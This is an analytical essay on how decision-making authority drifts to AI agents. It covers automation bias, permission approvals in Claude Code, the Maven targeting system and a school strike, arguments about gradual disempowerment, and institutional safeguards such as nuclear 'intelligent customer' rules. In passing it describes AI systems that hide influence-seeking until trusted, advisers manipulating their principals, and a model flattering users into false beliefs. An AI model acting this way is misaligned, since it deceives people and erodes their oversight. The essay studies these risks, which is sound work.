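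In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) found automation bias among education experts reviewing marked student work. Each piece came with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as either a person's or an AI's. When the score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the correct one if the score was labelled as an AI's. When it was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. Only the label varied, so neither lack of time nor the experts' incentives can explain the gap.

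As Athey and colleagues' model predicts, a better AI can make reviewers more careless. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, quotes an account of an older experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, in which 181 recruiters assessed 44 job applications. By that account, recruiters with a high-quality AI made worse decisions than those with a poor one or none. In the fact-checking experiment, people also made about a tenth less effort when they had the AI's estimates, but this was too little to cancel out the benefit of better information. The size of this effect is unlikely to be the same across different kinds of work.

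The value of overruling an algorithm depends on what the person knows that the algorithm doesn't. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) ran a field experiment in Peru's environmental enforcement agency, randomly giving analysts lists of cases drawn up by either their managers or an algorithm. The algorithm's lists reduced the share of cases finished on time by 5 percentage points. A manager who had insisted on her own list would have been right, whereas people who insisted on their own opinion in the fact-checking experiment were often wrong.

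### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

AI agents that write software can delete files or publish private data, so they often ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber cited an earlier figure of 93%.

Even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests if one command in 1,000 were dangerous. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work. A plan is probably easier for them to judge than a line of code in the middle of a long task, because it describes what they asked for. Many users have also chosen to see fewer requests. According to Anthropic, 62% have switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions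 start with the checks off.

Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, in which a separate AI system checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands.

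The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had none of their own files to lose. Developers working on their own projects might be more careful. But the decline over a session looks more like fatigue or habit, since the stakes stayed the same throughout.

Anthropic was promoting auto mode when it published these results, and it doesn't say how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the same test. Still, the gap is very large. Auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, so human approval added almost nothing to the automated check. Another 110 dangerous commands would have passed both.

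In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its subscription plans. Users who never chose a setting handed over a decision that had formally been theirs. They can take it back by pressing two keys, so this is hardly drift yet. It would begin to be drift if they ran so many agents at once that they could no longer go back to checking the commands themselves.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

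Experienced users seem to supervise in a different way. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company studied how people used Claude Code while manual approval was still the default. New users let it run without asking for approval in roughly 20% of sessions, according to Blockchain News. Among people who had used it for 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is a stretch of the agent's work between two messages from the user.)

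Anthropic describes the growing use of automatic approval as "a steady accumulation of trust". The interruptions suggest that at least some of these users were still watching, and were stepping in when something looked wrong instead of approving every step.

Interruptions may have increased partly because users who approve each step can stop the agent by refusing a request, while those who let it run have to interrupt it. An agent running freely may also do more in each turn, giving users more to interrupt. People who have reached 750 sessions may always have been more attentive than those who gave up after ten. The figures also don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments or how many mistakes they missed.

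Supervision can improve when a reviewer has fewer proposals to approve. Suppose four of the insurer's 400 daily proposals are wrong, and a reviewer with 72 seconds per file notices one error in five. She catches an average of 0.8 errors a day. Now suppose software picks out 40 files for her and approves the rest, so she has 12 minutes for each file she reviews. If three of the four wrong proposals are among the 40, and she notices four errors in five with the extra time, she catches an average of 2.4 a day, three times as many as before.

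This works only if the software picks the right files. If just one of the four wrong proposals is among the 40, she catches 0.8 errors a day, no more than before. Whoever designs the selection has a form of agenda control, because nobody will look at the errors it leaves out. The insurer can find out what the selection misses by adding a few files chosen at random.

### Does the design of AI agents make oversight worse?

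Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current AI agents damage the oversight they depend on: "oversight degrades the overseer". The user has to pursue her own task and supervise the agent at the same time. She must keep track of its plan, its tools and what it has already done, while it produces text faster than she can read it. Repeated requests for approval tire her, and she starts granting them without much thought. As she does less of the work herself, she also loses some of the skill she needs to check it.

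They add that the damage could feed back into the agents. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems using human approval. A tired user approves a confident, readable summary more quickly than an awkward one that admits doubts. If developers count her approval as a success, training will favour summaries that discourage scrutiny, and the next user will have even less reason to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval is not a reliable sign of correctness.

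The paper sets out a position and reports no new experiment. Its claim about fatigue is well supported and would predict the fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test. The feedback loop is still a hypothesis. A developer could test it by planting equally difficult errors in the work of successive versions of an agent and seeing whether users catch fewer of them. Users would have to be equally tired in each test, because greater fatigue could cause the same decline.

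In several of the experiments on advice, people trusted the AI too little, which also complicates the argument. Mitchell and colleagues might reply that judging one statement is much easier than supervising a long series of actions. They make a similar point about search engines, whose results people learned to use sensibly. A search engine only returns a page to evaluate, while an agent asks the user to authorise an action with consequences.

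Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with the objection that better explanations and clearer logs will solve the problem, but they point out that users seldom read explanations closely and that the explanations can be wrong. Better software also can't correct an employer's decision to reward reviewers for speed. They add that nobody has yet demonstrated AI so well aligned that oversight is unnecessary, and that training on the preferences of tired users may not produce it.

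Under their proposals, an agent could act alone within set limits, a person would review related actions in groups, and machines would check whatever needs no human judgement. Auto mode follows part of this advice. It could remove users from oversight or only relieve them of the dullest part, depending on whether they use the time it saves to examine the decisions that matter.

### Maven and the school at Minab

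When the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The system combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield, and proposed which unit should strike which target and how, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

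On that first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). According to Particle.news, the commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, acknowledged that his forces had used AI tools to help pick targets but insisted that humans had approved the strike. His statement establishes who had formal authority, but not whether the people who approved the strike were in a position to judge it.

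They had bad information. The school had once been part of an Iranian naval base, but a wall had separated it from the base since 2015, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. A preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States at fault and pointed to outdated targeting data. According to press reports relayed by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital tool, but the tool wasn't connected to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards but never updated its entry.

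AI's role is less clear. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed human analysts for the error. The base had probably been on a list of targets the military had compiled over decades, so the military would not have needed Maven to find it. In September, Bloomberg reported on an unreleased Pentagon review. According to Erfan's summary, officials involved in the review blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

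These accounts are partly compatible. People could have put the wrong entry in the database years earlier, and others could then have trusted a fast, impressive system too much to question it. The September report draws on officials closer to the investigation, so it deserves more weight than the March one on what the investigators concluded. But without the review, outsiders can't tell what "overreliance" meant. Investigators might have found that officers skipped a check because Maven had made it seem unnecessary, or only that the military had too few analysts left.

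The speed of the campaign makes the first explanation plausible. A Palantir architect has claimed that Maven cut the number of intelligence officers needed for targeting from 2,000 to 20. If 20 officers each worked 12 hours, they would have 240 hours between them, or about 14 minutes for each of 1,000 targets. That might be enough to confirm an entry in a database, but comparing old and new images and searching for public information about each site would probably take longer. Nobody has published how many people reviewed the targets that day or how long they took.

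But lack of time can't be the whole explanation, because the military had had more than ten years to notice the wall. Albergotti says that reviewers would normally have looked at the target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but with outdated information they would have had little reason to doubt it. This is the radiologists' problem of overlapping information. Several people can approve a target in good faith, but their agreement means little if they all rely on the same old entry. A few minutes with a recent image might have done more to save the school than another hour with the same file.

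Albergotti thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it could have compared the images or found the school online. That may be true of an AI system instructed to look for civilians, but people can use AI in targeting without giving it that instruction. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined American strikes in Somalia during Maven's early years and found no evidence that Maven had reduced civilian harm. Maven has changed a great deal since then, and comparing years can't separate its effect from other changes in the fighting.

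Better evidence would require the military to record what AI contributed to each strike. When reporters asked about an earlier strike that had killed a civilian, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). Without such a record, commanders can't compare strikes in which officers relied on Maven with other strikes, or find out how often a human reviewer stopped a strike.

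## The argument that authority will pass to AI agents

Each mechanism described so far can shift control over particular decisions in a particular organisation. Some researchers expect AI to set off most of them at once, in governments, companies and armies, until people keep their formal authority over society but can no longer steer it. Their argument needs five premises:

1. Real authority goes to whoever has the information, supplies the options, knows how to do the work, is costly to replace and has the time, whatever that executor intends.
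2. AI agents will do most of the work that brings these advantages.
3. Competition and speed will stop principals from paying to keep up.
4. The agents' choices will differ from the principals' in ways that matter.
5. The shift will spread from one institution to the next and be hard to reverse.

Most of this argument comes from two works. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects AI systems to become very good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly. For instance, reported crimes are easier to count than actual crimes, so an AI system assigned to lower the count might suppress complaints. People would fix such problems for a while, but eventually the fixes would become too complicated to design without AI. Christiano imagines investors who own shares in increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while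 their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded.

Christiano also worries that training may produce some AI systems that seek influence for themselves. Such a system would behave well as long as doing so brought it more work and trust, so tests of good behaviour wouldn't expose it. During a war or natural disaster, many automated systems might then fail together, and people might be unable to recover. In a less dramatic version, leaders discover that their authority is only "nominal", for example when a general gives an order and nothing happens.

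In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people to function. If AI systems take over the work, people lose that source of influence, and voting and consumer choice may become less effective too. This argument doesn't depend on AI systems seeking influence. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička summarises the argument in stages before criticising it. In his summary, people lose their jobs and their part in economic decisions, AI-generated material reshapes culture, and the state becomes an effective bureaucracy in which citizens hardly take part. Each change makes the others more likely.

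### Whether control follows the work

The evidence that control tends to pass to whoever does the work comes from people and companies, and little of it involves a deliberate attempt to take control. The makers of naval spare parts probably never set out to decide which warship the US Navy would repair first. But a determined principal can resist the tendency. Congress got the Federal Trade Commission to change course within four years, and the Post Office could have asked Fujitsu for more records than it did.

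The economist Robin Hanson replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that nothing in the large body of research on delegation predicts disaster from more capable executors. Economists' models usually assume perfectly rational executors, who are in effect infinitely clever, yet the principal's losses are still limited. Hanson gives the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing ministers, where it is far from obvious that cleverer ministers would leave the child worse off.

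Hanson may well be right about that, but his objection is about how well off the principal is, and she can become better off while losing control. In the worked example based on Aghion and Tirole's model, the head teacher did better with a well-informed AI agent than with her deputy, even though she got her own way less often. The young monarch could likewise grow richer every year while having less and less say in how the kingdom is run.

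Christiano has also said that his scenario doesn't depend on unusually large losses from delegation. AI systems would gain a little influence from each job, as human executors do, and the serious damage would come later, from how they used that influence. Economic models of delegation cover little of that stage because they normally end when the job is done. They also tend to assume that somebody can enforce the contract, but the general whose orders have no effect can't.

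Hanson lists conditions that make delegation harder for the principal. For example, she may be unable to see what the executors do, they may be hard to replace because they are unique, or they may be able to coordinate easily with one another. AI agents are easier to manage than people in some of these respects and harder in others.

### How AI agents differ from human executors

The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, regards the economic theory of delegation and the common law of agency as robust frameworks for thinking about AI agents. They probably are, but both developed around human agents, and AI agents differ from people in several ways that affect how far the evidence about officials and contractors applies to them.

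Software can log everything an AI agent does, whereas no deputy head writes down each timetable he considered and rejected. The log also lets people rerun a case with one instruction changed, as in the test of the grants office. If the school dislikes the agent, it may be able to try another the same day. These are large advantages for a principal who uses them, but she still needs access to the logs and somebody who can read them. Fujitsu's system kept detailed records too, but the subpostmasters couldn't see them.

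An AI agent has no pension, no promotion to hope for and no professional reputation, so it lacks many of the motives that lead officials to hide mistakes or enlarge their departments. The influence-seeking systems Christiano describes would have another motive for such behavior, but he admits that he doesn't know how often training would produce them. Officials' self-interest also protects the principal, since the risk of losing their jobs or going to prison gives them a reason to obey the law. Similarly, a government that depends on soldiers has to worry about whether they will fire on a crowd, and Kulveit and colleagues fear losing this kind of restraint.

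AI agents can check one another cheaply, and the automated checker in Anthropic's test caught far more dangerous commands than people did. But copies of one model share its errors. Suppose a checker misses 10% of improper payments. If a second checker's mistakes were independent, the pair would miss only 1%. If both were copies of the same model, and 8 of those 10 percentage points came from a type of payment the model always misses, the pair would miss just over 8%, even if their other mistakes were independent. Adding more copies could not bring the rate below 8%.

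Using another company's model as a checker helps only to the extent that it misses different errors, and Park found, using business dilemmas, that rival models can be very alike. Copies of the same model might also coordinate more easily than strangers do, and easier coordination is one of the conditions on Hanson's list.

On balance, these differences seem to make it easier for a principal to notice that she is losing control and to take it back, if she prepares for it. They help less if she never looks at the logs and has the same model do the work and check it.

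### How much of the work AI agents do

Software companies are the best place to look for an answer, because AI agents have probably taken on more of the work there than anywhere else. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic said Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September 2026. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.

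The two figures don't conflict, because they come from different companies and measure different things. An AI system can write nearly all of a program while a person decides what the program should do. DeepMind's figure is more relevant to the question of authority. People were still involved in most changes at this leading AI company, which is evidence against the idea that AI agents had already taken over.

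It is less clear how much control they had. "Steer or contribute" could cover both an engineer who redesigned a program and one who typed a sentence and accepted the result. If an agent drafts three designs and an engineer picks one, the engineer has steered the change, but the agent had agenda control. The remaining 12% of changes are equally hard to interpret, since they might be routine updates that nobody would want to spend time on. It would help to know how that share changed over the previous year, and how often engineers insisted on something the agent hadn't proposed.

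Software is also unusually easy to automate because a program can often test whether the code works, whereas no such quick test exists for a timetable, a road or a prosecution. The premise is a forecast, and on present evidence AI agents haven't reached the point it describes. But even Tom Davidson, a leading critic of *Gradual Disempowerment*, agrees in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people will eventually do almost none of the work or the decision-making. He thinks this would be good if the AI systems were well aligned.

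### Whether competition stops people from keeping up

As AI agents make the rest of a job cheaper, a human check accounts for a larger share of the total cost. Suppose an insurer pays a reviewer £30 an hour and each claim takes three minutes to check, so a check costs £1.50. When people handled claims for £40 each, the check added less than 4% to the cost. If AI agents handle a claim for £2, the same check adds 75%, and someone will surely propose dropping it.

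Competition wouldn't necessarily force the insurer to drop the check. If the average claim is worth £1,000, a £1.50 check costs only 0.15% of what the insurer pays out, so a rival that skipped it could hardly charge noticeably less. The pressure here would come from a manager with a handling budget to cut. Competitive pressure would be much stronger in a business that sells the processing itself, because the £1.50 would be a large part of its price.

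Speed is a harder problem because money can't always solve it. An insurer can hire more reviewers and divide the claims among them, but no number of reviewers can make a three-minute judgement in one second. In some cyberattacks, the opponent acts faster than a person can think, so the principal may have to set the rules in advance or lose. Christiano expects states that "put on the brakes" to fall behind economically and militarily.

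The largest recent survey of expert opinion on such pressures is a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates, see each other's anonymous answers and reasons, and then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. One was "competitive dynamics", meaning a race between AI developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems. On average, the experts who rated this risk estimated a 16.6% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took new measures, and a 7% chance with pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

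Catastrophic harm here means more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. The financial threshold is fairly low, since the most expensive hurricanes have passed it. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had volunteered, and such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. Their estimates are also about the race to build AI, so they are only indirect evidence about whether an insurer or a ministry will stop checking its agents.

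The fall from 16.6% to 7% was one of the largest in the study, which suggests that the panel thought ordinary policy could do a lot to restrain competition. Part of the fall may simply reflect that a high estimate has further to drop. Davidson is even more optimistic. He points out that only a few countries and companies lead in AI, that they deal with each other repeatedly, and that truthful AI advisers could warn their leaders of what was coming. He finds it hard to see why those leaders would keep competing until they lost control themselves.

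Competition is therefore a real pressure but probably not an irresistible one. Individual organisations are likely to stop keeping up quite often, for ordinary reasons such as budget. Every important institution would do so only if governments also failed to set any common minimum, or if competition between states made one useless.

### Whether the agents would choose differently

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues looked for signs that people were already handing their judgement to an AI system. Three of the four researchers, including Sharma, worked at Anthropic or with a group that studies these risks, and the team had access to 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect privacy, AI models read the conversations. A small model discarded plainly irrelevant ones, such as those that were purely technical, and Claude Opus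 4.5 rated the rest on a scale from none to severe.

The ratings covered three dangers, which were that a conversation might leave the user with false beliefs, that she might let Claude make moral judgements for her, and that she might let it make personal decisions that ought to reflect her own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two were rarer, though each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations.

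Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of all use.

These figures describe the potential for harm. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have acted on a false belief, and in 0.018%, a user appeared to regret a message that Claude had written. Some people had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude and later told Claude things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because people who regret a message may never return to tell Claude.

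The method was fairly rough. Over 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of the human ratings, but the scale had only four levels, so the two could still have disagreed often. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow a user who came to rely on Claude over months.

The study offers only limited support for the idea that AI agents will want something different from their principals. In the most common pattern among the cases of false belief, Claude agreed too readily with what the user already thought. That can do real harm, but it is more like an adviser flattering a client than an executor pursuing its own plans. The users were also individuals asking for advice, while the argument is mostly about organisations that delegate work to AI agents.

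The study offers stronger evidence about why the problem might go uncorrected. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. Ratings fell below average when users showed regret over something they had done. But when users had come to believe something false, their ratings stayed above average, presumably because they didn't know it was false. A company that competes for approval would get no warning from these customers. The researchers also tested one model that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people prefer, and it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged potentially harmful answers.

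Davidson doubts that a moderate mismatch between people and AI systems would last. If AI systems were mostly well aligned, people could use them to fix what was still wrong. If they were badly misaligned, they might sabotage that work, but then the danger would be a deliberate seizure of power rather than a gradual shift. He does say a moderate mismatch could persist if people came to prefer AI systems that flatter them and stopped wanting to hear the truth. The ratings in *Who's in Charge?* make that a little more plausible.

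### Whose choices they would be

An AI agent's choice may belong to whoever configured or supplied it. Rewording the instructions, as in the grants office test, shows how much control the configurer has. If only the supplier can change the result, by retraining the model or altering the service, the supplier has control. Authority has passed to the model only if its behaviour persists even when both try to change it.

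The head teacher can't get science in the mornings whichever of these has happened, so the difference may not matter much to her. But it matters a great deal for society. A court can give orders to a supplier, because a supplier has directors, an address and assets, and a configurer can lose his job. If everyone responsible for a model has tried and failed to control it, there is nobody left for a court to give orders to.

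Davidson expects that if AI systems did what their owners wanted, most versions of gradual disempowerment would end with a small number of people in charge. He guesses that a world in which all humans lose control of well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He made this rough estimate after a couple of days with the paper, but the reasoning is sound. Someone owns the agents, and if the agents obey, their owner gains the power that other people lose.

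The Delphi panel's answers suggest that "authority will pass to AI agents" is often shorthand for authority passing to the companies that supply them. For nearly all the risks, the experts held developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators highly or primarily responsible, and people affected by AI at most moderately responsible. The experts were judging who ought to act and who could, so their answers don't show who controls what AI agents do.

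### Whether the shift would spread and last

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared delegation on a huge scale to hiring 100 billion employees. By the time people wanted to undo it, they would have no other way to get the work done, and the new workforce would be powerful enough to stop them. Almost everybody "doing anything in the world" would oppose going back.

Davidson thinks a gradual shift would leave people time to understand it and respond, with AI to help them. He also doubts people would lose their economic power. They might earn no wages, but they would still own companies and land and could tax AI systems' earnings. If everybody were losing control, they would all have a strong reason to act.

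David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, replies with the example of the English aristocracy. Before the Industrial Revolution, aristocrats owned the land, had all the political connections and could see what was happening, yet they mostly didn't share in the huge new source of wealth that appeared. Kings, who had once owned everything, ended up as figureheads. The comparison shows that owning the old assets isn't always enough to keep power. But factory owners and merchants replaced the aristocrats, so it supports Davidson's prediction of a new elite at least as well as it supports the prediction that everyone will lose control.

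Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways in which one loss of control leads to another, but Jedlička objects that they neglect the ways in which people might resist. He borrows an image from a history of warfare, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People also react to what they expect. A bank can fail because customers believe it will, and fear of losing control to AI might similarly cause a political upheaval long before AI systems could take control.

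This is a good objection to any claim that the shift is inevitable. Jedlička recognises that it is less reassuring about the outcome, because an upheaval could be violent and lock-in is one of the social mechanisms he lists. He uses historical analogies mainly to suggest possibilities, and they can't show that resistance would come in time or be aimed at the right thing. Christiano also expects popular movements for reform but thinks most would be badly directed.

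In the cases in earlier sections, principals that discovered they had lost control, or regained some of it, usually had help from somebody who didn't depend on the executor. The High Court exposed the faults in Horizon, and an inspector general reconstructed how the Army had given in to KBR. That help would be much weaker if courts, auditors and journalists relied on the same few AI models as the organisations they examined. The spread of AI agents to the people who check institutions may therefore matter more than the number of institutions that use them.

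### What a catastrophe would need

An ordinary loss of control needs much less than a catastrophe does.

| Premise | Ordinary loss of control | Catastrophe | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control follows the work | Needed | Needed | Good for people and companies, indirect for AI agents |
| AI agents do most of the work | Needed in one organisation | Needed in the most powerful institutions | A forecast; people still steered most of DeepMind's code changes |
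| Competition and speed stop principals from keeping up | Any reason for not keeping up will do | Needed almost everywhere | Mixed; experts think policy could help a lot |
| The agents choose differently | Not needed | Needed, with large or widely shared differences | Some clear mismatches, mostly small so far |
| The shift spreads and lasts | Not needed | Needed | Mostly theory and analogy |

By the test for drift, a school can lose control of its timetable to an AI agent even if the agent makes excellent timetables. Many organisations could lose control in this way over the next few years without endangering anyone's life. The Delphi panel's answers fit this distinction between losing control and severe harm. When the experts named the risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI was the eighth most common choice, but it ranked only twentieth of 24 for severity.

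*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) also argues that delegation to AI systems isn't in itself permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to replace the systems or revise the arrangement. Disempowerment becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to regain control. Human extinction would need a further explanation of why nobody anywhere managed to survive or adapt. Evidence for one of these steps doesn't count as evidence for the next.

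The one real disagreement about the premises is whether the argument needs to show that AI agents would choose badly. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as an extreme outcome even if people stay alive and prosperous, so on their view losing the ability to choose would be enough for a catastrophe. Somebody who cares only about results would want evidence that the agents' choices were harmful.

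### Whether people should hand decisions over

That disagreement became public in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on a dispute over whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent AI. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), the report described people inside Anthropic who believed sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a loss of "agency and control".

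Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". The Straits Times noted that he didn't address his earlier remarks on the subject. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that he also accused rival chief executives of dealing in slogans, and that Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman agreed with him.

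Davidson has made the case for a general handover, which none of these executives argued for. He writes that people are selfish, closed-minded and often incompetent, and that a well-aligned AI could be better in every respect. Handing over to it might even increase people's effective control, because more of what they wanted would happen. Refusing could then be "a grave mistake", which Davidson compares to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions.

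The comparison is useful partly because it shows how a superintelligent AI would differ from a child monarch's regent. A regent governs for a limited time and other adults can judge whether he does it well, but people wouldn't grow up to overtake the AI and might have no one independent to consult. Davidson's case depends on the AI being aligned and on people being able to tell whether it is, which the users who gave Claude high ratings after it had confirmed their false beliefs could not do.

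Amodei argued that society should never trade "legitimacy or self-determination" for efficiency or security, so in his view, even if AI made better decisions, that wouldn't be a sufficient reason to hand them over. A supporter of the handover could answer that voters might choose it freely. Amodei's objection would be much weaker if voters could later take the authority back, because that would be ordinary delegation. But with an irreversible handover, voters would also be deciding for later generations who had no vote.

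Amodei accepted that AI should act more independently in some kinds of work, but he opposed handing government over to it. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a repost of Axios' coverage, gives his examples of driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish. He thought such independence would often be desirable and save many lives, although it might make sense to slow or stop some uses to protect jobs, or to limit how far AI can develop more powerful AI by itself.

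The line between doing a task and governing is clear enough for a car but much less clear in an office, where authority has usually drifted to people through the tasks they did. The Dutch officials who estimated shopkeepers' incomes were processing forms, and so were the designers who later wrote the tax software. If an AI agent sorts applications for student grants, its employer may see this as a task, but the agent is also deciding who can afford to study.

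## Keeping the ability to check and to replace the executor

An employer who can't tell in advance which tasks contain important decisions can still keep the ability to check any of the work and to give it to someone else. Regulators, armies and governments have tried several ways of doing this with human executors. The surviving examples are a biased sample, because few people write about schemes that were dropped to save money. The schemes that lasted may also have had unusually favourable conditions.

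### The intelligent customer

A company that runs a nuclear site in Britain may hire contractors for work that affects safety, but it can't hand over the responsibility. It has to remain an "intelligent customer", able to see when work is needed, specify it, supervise it and judge the result before accepting it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) explains to inspectors how to test this. The legal force comes from Condition 36 of the site licence, which requires the company to have enough staff and money to operate safely and to control any reorganisation that might affect safety.

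The rule is meant to prevent the loss of in-house competence, but it doesn't require the operator to be able to do everything itself. If a contractor prepares a safety case, the documented argument that a plant is safe, the operator's staff must understand the limits of the analysis, challenge its data and assumptions, and be able to lead the presentation of the safety case to the regulator. They needn't be able to repeat the detailed analysis. Leading the presentation is a good test for rubber-stamping, since a manager who approved a document without understanding it will struggle to defend it to an inspector.

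The rule also helps prevent lock-in, because operators must plan for losing a contractor who is the only source of an essential skill. The designer of a new reactor initially holds most of the knowledge about it, and ONR expects the operator to have a plan for bringing that knowledge in-house as construction proceeds.

The people who check the work needn't be employees. An "embedded" contractor, trained by the operator and working under its procedures, can count as part of the intelligent customer. ONR regards direct employment as generally the most secure arrangement and expects operators to justify their balance of employees and contractors, but allowing contractors is an obvious way the requirement could weaken.

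The guide doesn't estimate what this costs. The operator has to pay skilled people to spend much of their time checking, even in years when they find nothing. The requirement has lasted, probably because an outsider enforces it, so a manager who wants to cut these posts has to justify the cut to someone who doesn't benefit from the saving. Evidence that the requirement prevents accidents is harder to find. ONR says decisions about contractors contributed directly to problems at the Flamanville and Olkiluoto reactor projects and to the Deepwater Horizon explosion. Those cases show that poor oversight can be dangerous, but they can't show how much the rule reduces the risk without a count of badly supervised sites where nothing happened.

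### Bringing government IT back in-house

The British government set up the Government Digital Service (GDS) in 2011, after years of depending on a few large IT suppliers. Its staff built GOV.UK, which replaced 1,882 websites within three years. The government also broke up large contracts and opened online marketplaces to smaller firms. These firms won 44% of the spending on one marketplace in 2023/24, according to Think Digital Partners' *A decade after breaking up Big IT* (2025).

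Breaking up the contracts also removed the companies that had made the parts work together, so departments had to coordinate dozens of suppliers themselves. A principal who replaces one powerful supplier with many needs more in-house competence than before, and many departments didn't have it.

The UK government's *State of digital government review* (2025) shows that the public sector still depended heavily on outside suppliers. In 2023 it spent about £26 billion on digital technology and data, with less than 20% going to permanent staff and 55% to contractors, consultants and companies that run IT services. Only 28% of the leaders surveyed thought their organisation had enough internal capability to monitor its suppliers and improve their performance. Spending with companies that run services exceeded the contract value by more than half.

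These figures are a poor measure of what GDS achieved. They include hospitals, councils and police forces, over which it had little power, and the review gives no comparable figures for 2011. But they suggest that an excellent central team won't end dependence elsewhere if the budget rules encourage it. Headcount limits made it easier to hire a contractor, at an average of £182,000 a year, than a permanent employee at £61,000. Some of that gap may reflect different jobs, but less than a third of leaders thought the balance of contractors and permanent staff was cost-effective.

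The savings are also uncertain. The review forecasts that a shared sign-in system costing about £305 million will bring £1.75 billion in benefits over five years. One shared IT service did cut its costs per user by 10%. Britain, like many other countries, has little evidence of this kind. Only one in four member countries analyses the costs and benefits of completed digital projects, according to the OECD's *Governing digital investment and capabilities to deliver at scale*.

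The DVLA, which licenses British drivers, has gone further than most in keeping its own engineers. It has done most of its IT work in-house since 2015 and recruits all its junior software engineers through its own training programmes. But having engineers didn't guarantee them time for maintenance. The agency delayed repairs to a high-risk system when it diverted the money to deal with an urgent change in the law.

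### Two engines for one fighter

In the 1970s, Pratt & Whitney made the engines for America's F-14, F-15 and F-16 fighters. Its F100 engine, used in the F-15 and F-16, wore out quickly and sometimes stalled so badly that the pilot had to shut it down and restart it in flight, which was especially dangerous in the single-engine F-16. The Air Force and Pratt couldn't agree on who should pay for the repairs. Meanwhile, General Electric (GE), which had lost all three contracts, had built a demonstration engine with its own money. Camm recounts in *The Development of the F100-PW-220 and F110-GE-100 Engines* that the Air Force began to fund GE's engine in 1979, partly as a threat to make Pratt perform better.

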